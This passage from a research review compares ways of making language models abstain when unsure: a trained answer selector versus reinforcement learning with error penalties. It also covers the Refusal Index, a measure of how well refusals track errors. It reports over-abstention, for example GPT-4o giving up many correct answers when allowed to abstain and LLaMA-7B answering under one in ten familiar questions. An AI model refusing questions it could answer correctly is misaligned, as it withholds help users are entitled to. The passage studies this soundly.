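On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated confidence did, with fewer errors, and scored higher with all three seeds. At a threshold of 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the calibrated confidence. At 0.85, the original model's confidence was high enough to answer only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9%, with 11.3% of those answers wrong. Both methods chose from the same proposed answers, so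 the whole gain comes from better selection. Refitting the original model's confidence to the selector's 8,000 training labels gave no improvement, which suggests that the selector had learned new signs of error.

The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. For instance, varying the penalty with the stated threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds but lowered it by 0.019 with the third. The trained models also hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best version's answer rate by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the version whose penalty never changed.

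Terven and colleagues identify an obstacle in GRPO-style training, which uses only the differences between scores within a group of responses. If every response in the group is an answer, a right one scores $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, so the difference is 1 whatever the threshold $t$. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

These results don't show that selectors are better than reinforcement learning in general. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run used only 504 because the researchers had to limit computing time. Even so, a run took about two hours, compared with under 40 minutes for a selector. In an earlier phase of the project, with other test questions and thresholds, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning with penalties for errors, and −0.133 when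 the training only rewarded right answers. Penalising errors clearly helped, although the details of the penalty made no reliable difference.

On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The selector still ranked answers fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA, but its confidence was too high. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were. (CoCal's confidence scores stayed better calibrated when Ni and colleagues moved from mathematics to factual questions.)

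Part of the shortfall may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. With those labels corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

### Measuring over-abstention

A low error rate can hide a lot of over-abstention. LLaMA-7B trained with R-Tuning-R answered fewer than one in ten familiar MMLU questions. To measure over-abstention, researchers need to know what the model would have answered had it not abstained.

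The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues provides a baseline without abstention, because the same models first had to answer every question. GPT-4o then got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. The option to abstain thus reduced right answers by 34 and wrong answers by 23 per 100 questions. At $t = 0.5$, GPT-4o's score fell from 27 points per 100 questions to 17. The prompt had encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

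Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turned such a comparison into a measure called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. It takes two passes to estimate:

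1. The model answers a set of questions and may refuse.
2. The model has to answer the questions it refused.
3. A program counts how many questions fall into each combination of refused or answered and right or wrong.
4. A statistical model treats refusing and being wrong as two bell-shaped variables that each cross a cut-off. The program finds the correlation $\rho$ that best fits the counts and converts it to a rank correlation, $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$.

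Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. If it would get 35 of the refused questions wrong, the other 15 refusals are over-abstention. In this evenly split case, $\rho = \sin\left(2\pi(0.35 - 0.25)\right) = 0.59$, and the Refusal Index is 0.57. If it would get only 25 of the refused questions wrong, as expected by chance, the index would be 0.

Making a model more or less cautious should move its threshold without changing the order in which it would refuse questions. Pan and colleagues tested this on five models with four prompts that encouraged more or less refusal. The index varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 22% for the F-score, a common combination of accuracy and answer rate. For Gemma-3-12B, however, the index varied by 23%. The index also agreed closely with an AUROC based on 100 samples per question, a measure that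 takes far more computation.

Across 16 models from 2024 and 2025, the index was only weakly related to accuracy, which explained about 24% of its variation on SimpleQA. It wasn't strongly related to model size either. The developer was a better predictor. The Claude models and all but one of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and methods, but with only a few models from each developer, they can't tell which differences matter.

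The index also varied with the supplied text. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts with no text supplied. The average fell to 0.24 when the test included questions whose text contradicted itself, and to 0.32 when it included questions whose text lacked the answer. Users of systems that look up documents before answering therefore shouldn't assume that a model will refuse well when the search fails.

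Rankings of models by the index agreed only moderately across datasets and prompts. On a scale where random rankings score 0.25 and identical ones 1, agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.90 for the F-score. But most of the F-score's agreement came from accuracy and refusal rates. After Pan and colleagues removed the influence of both, agreement was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for the F-score. The index also doesn't show whether a model's threshold suits its use, because a model that refuses 95% of questions can have the same index as one that refuses 20%.
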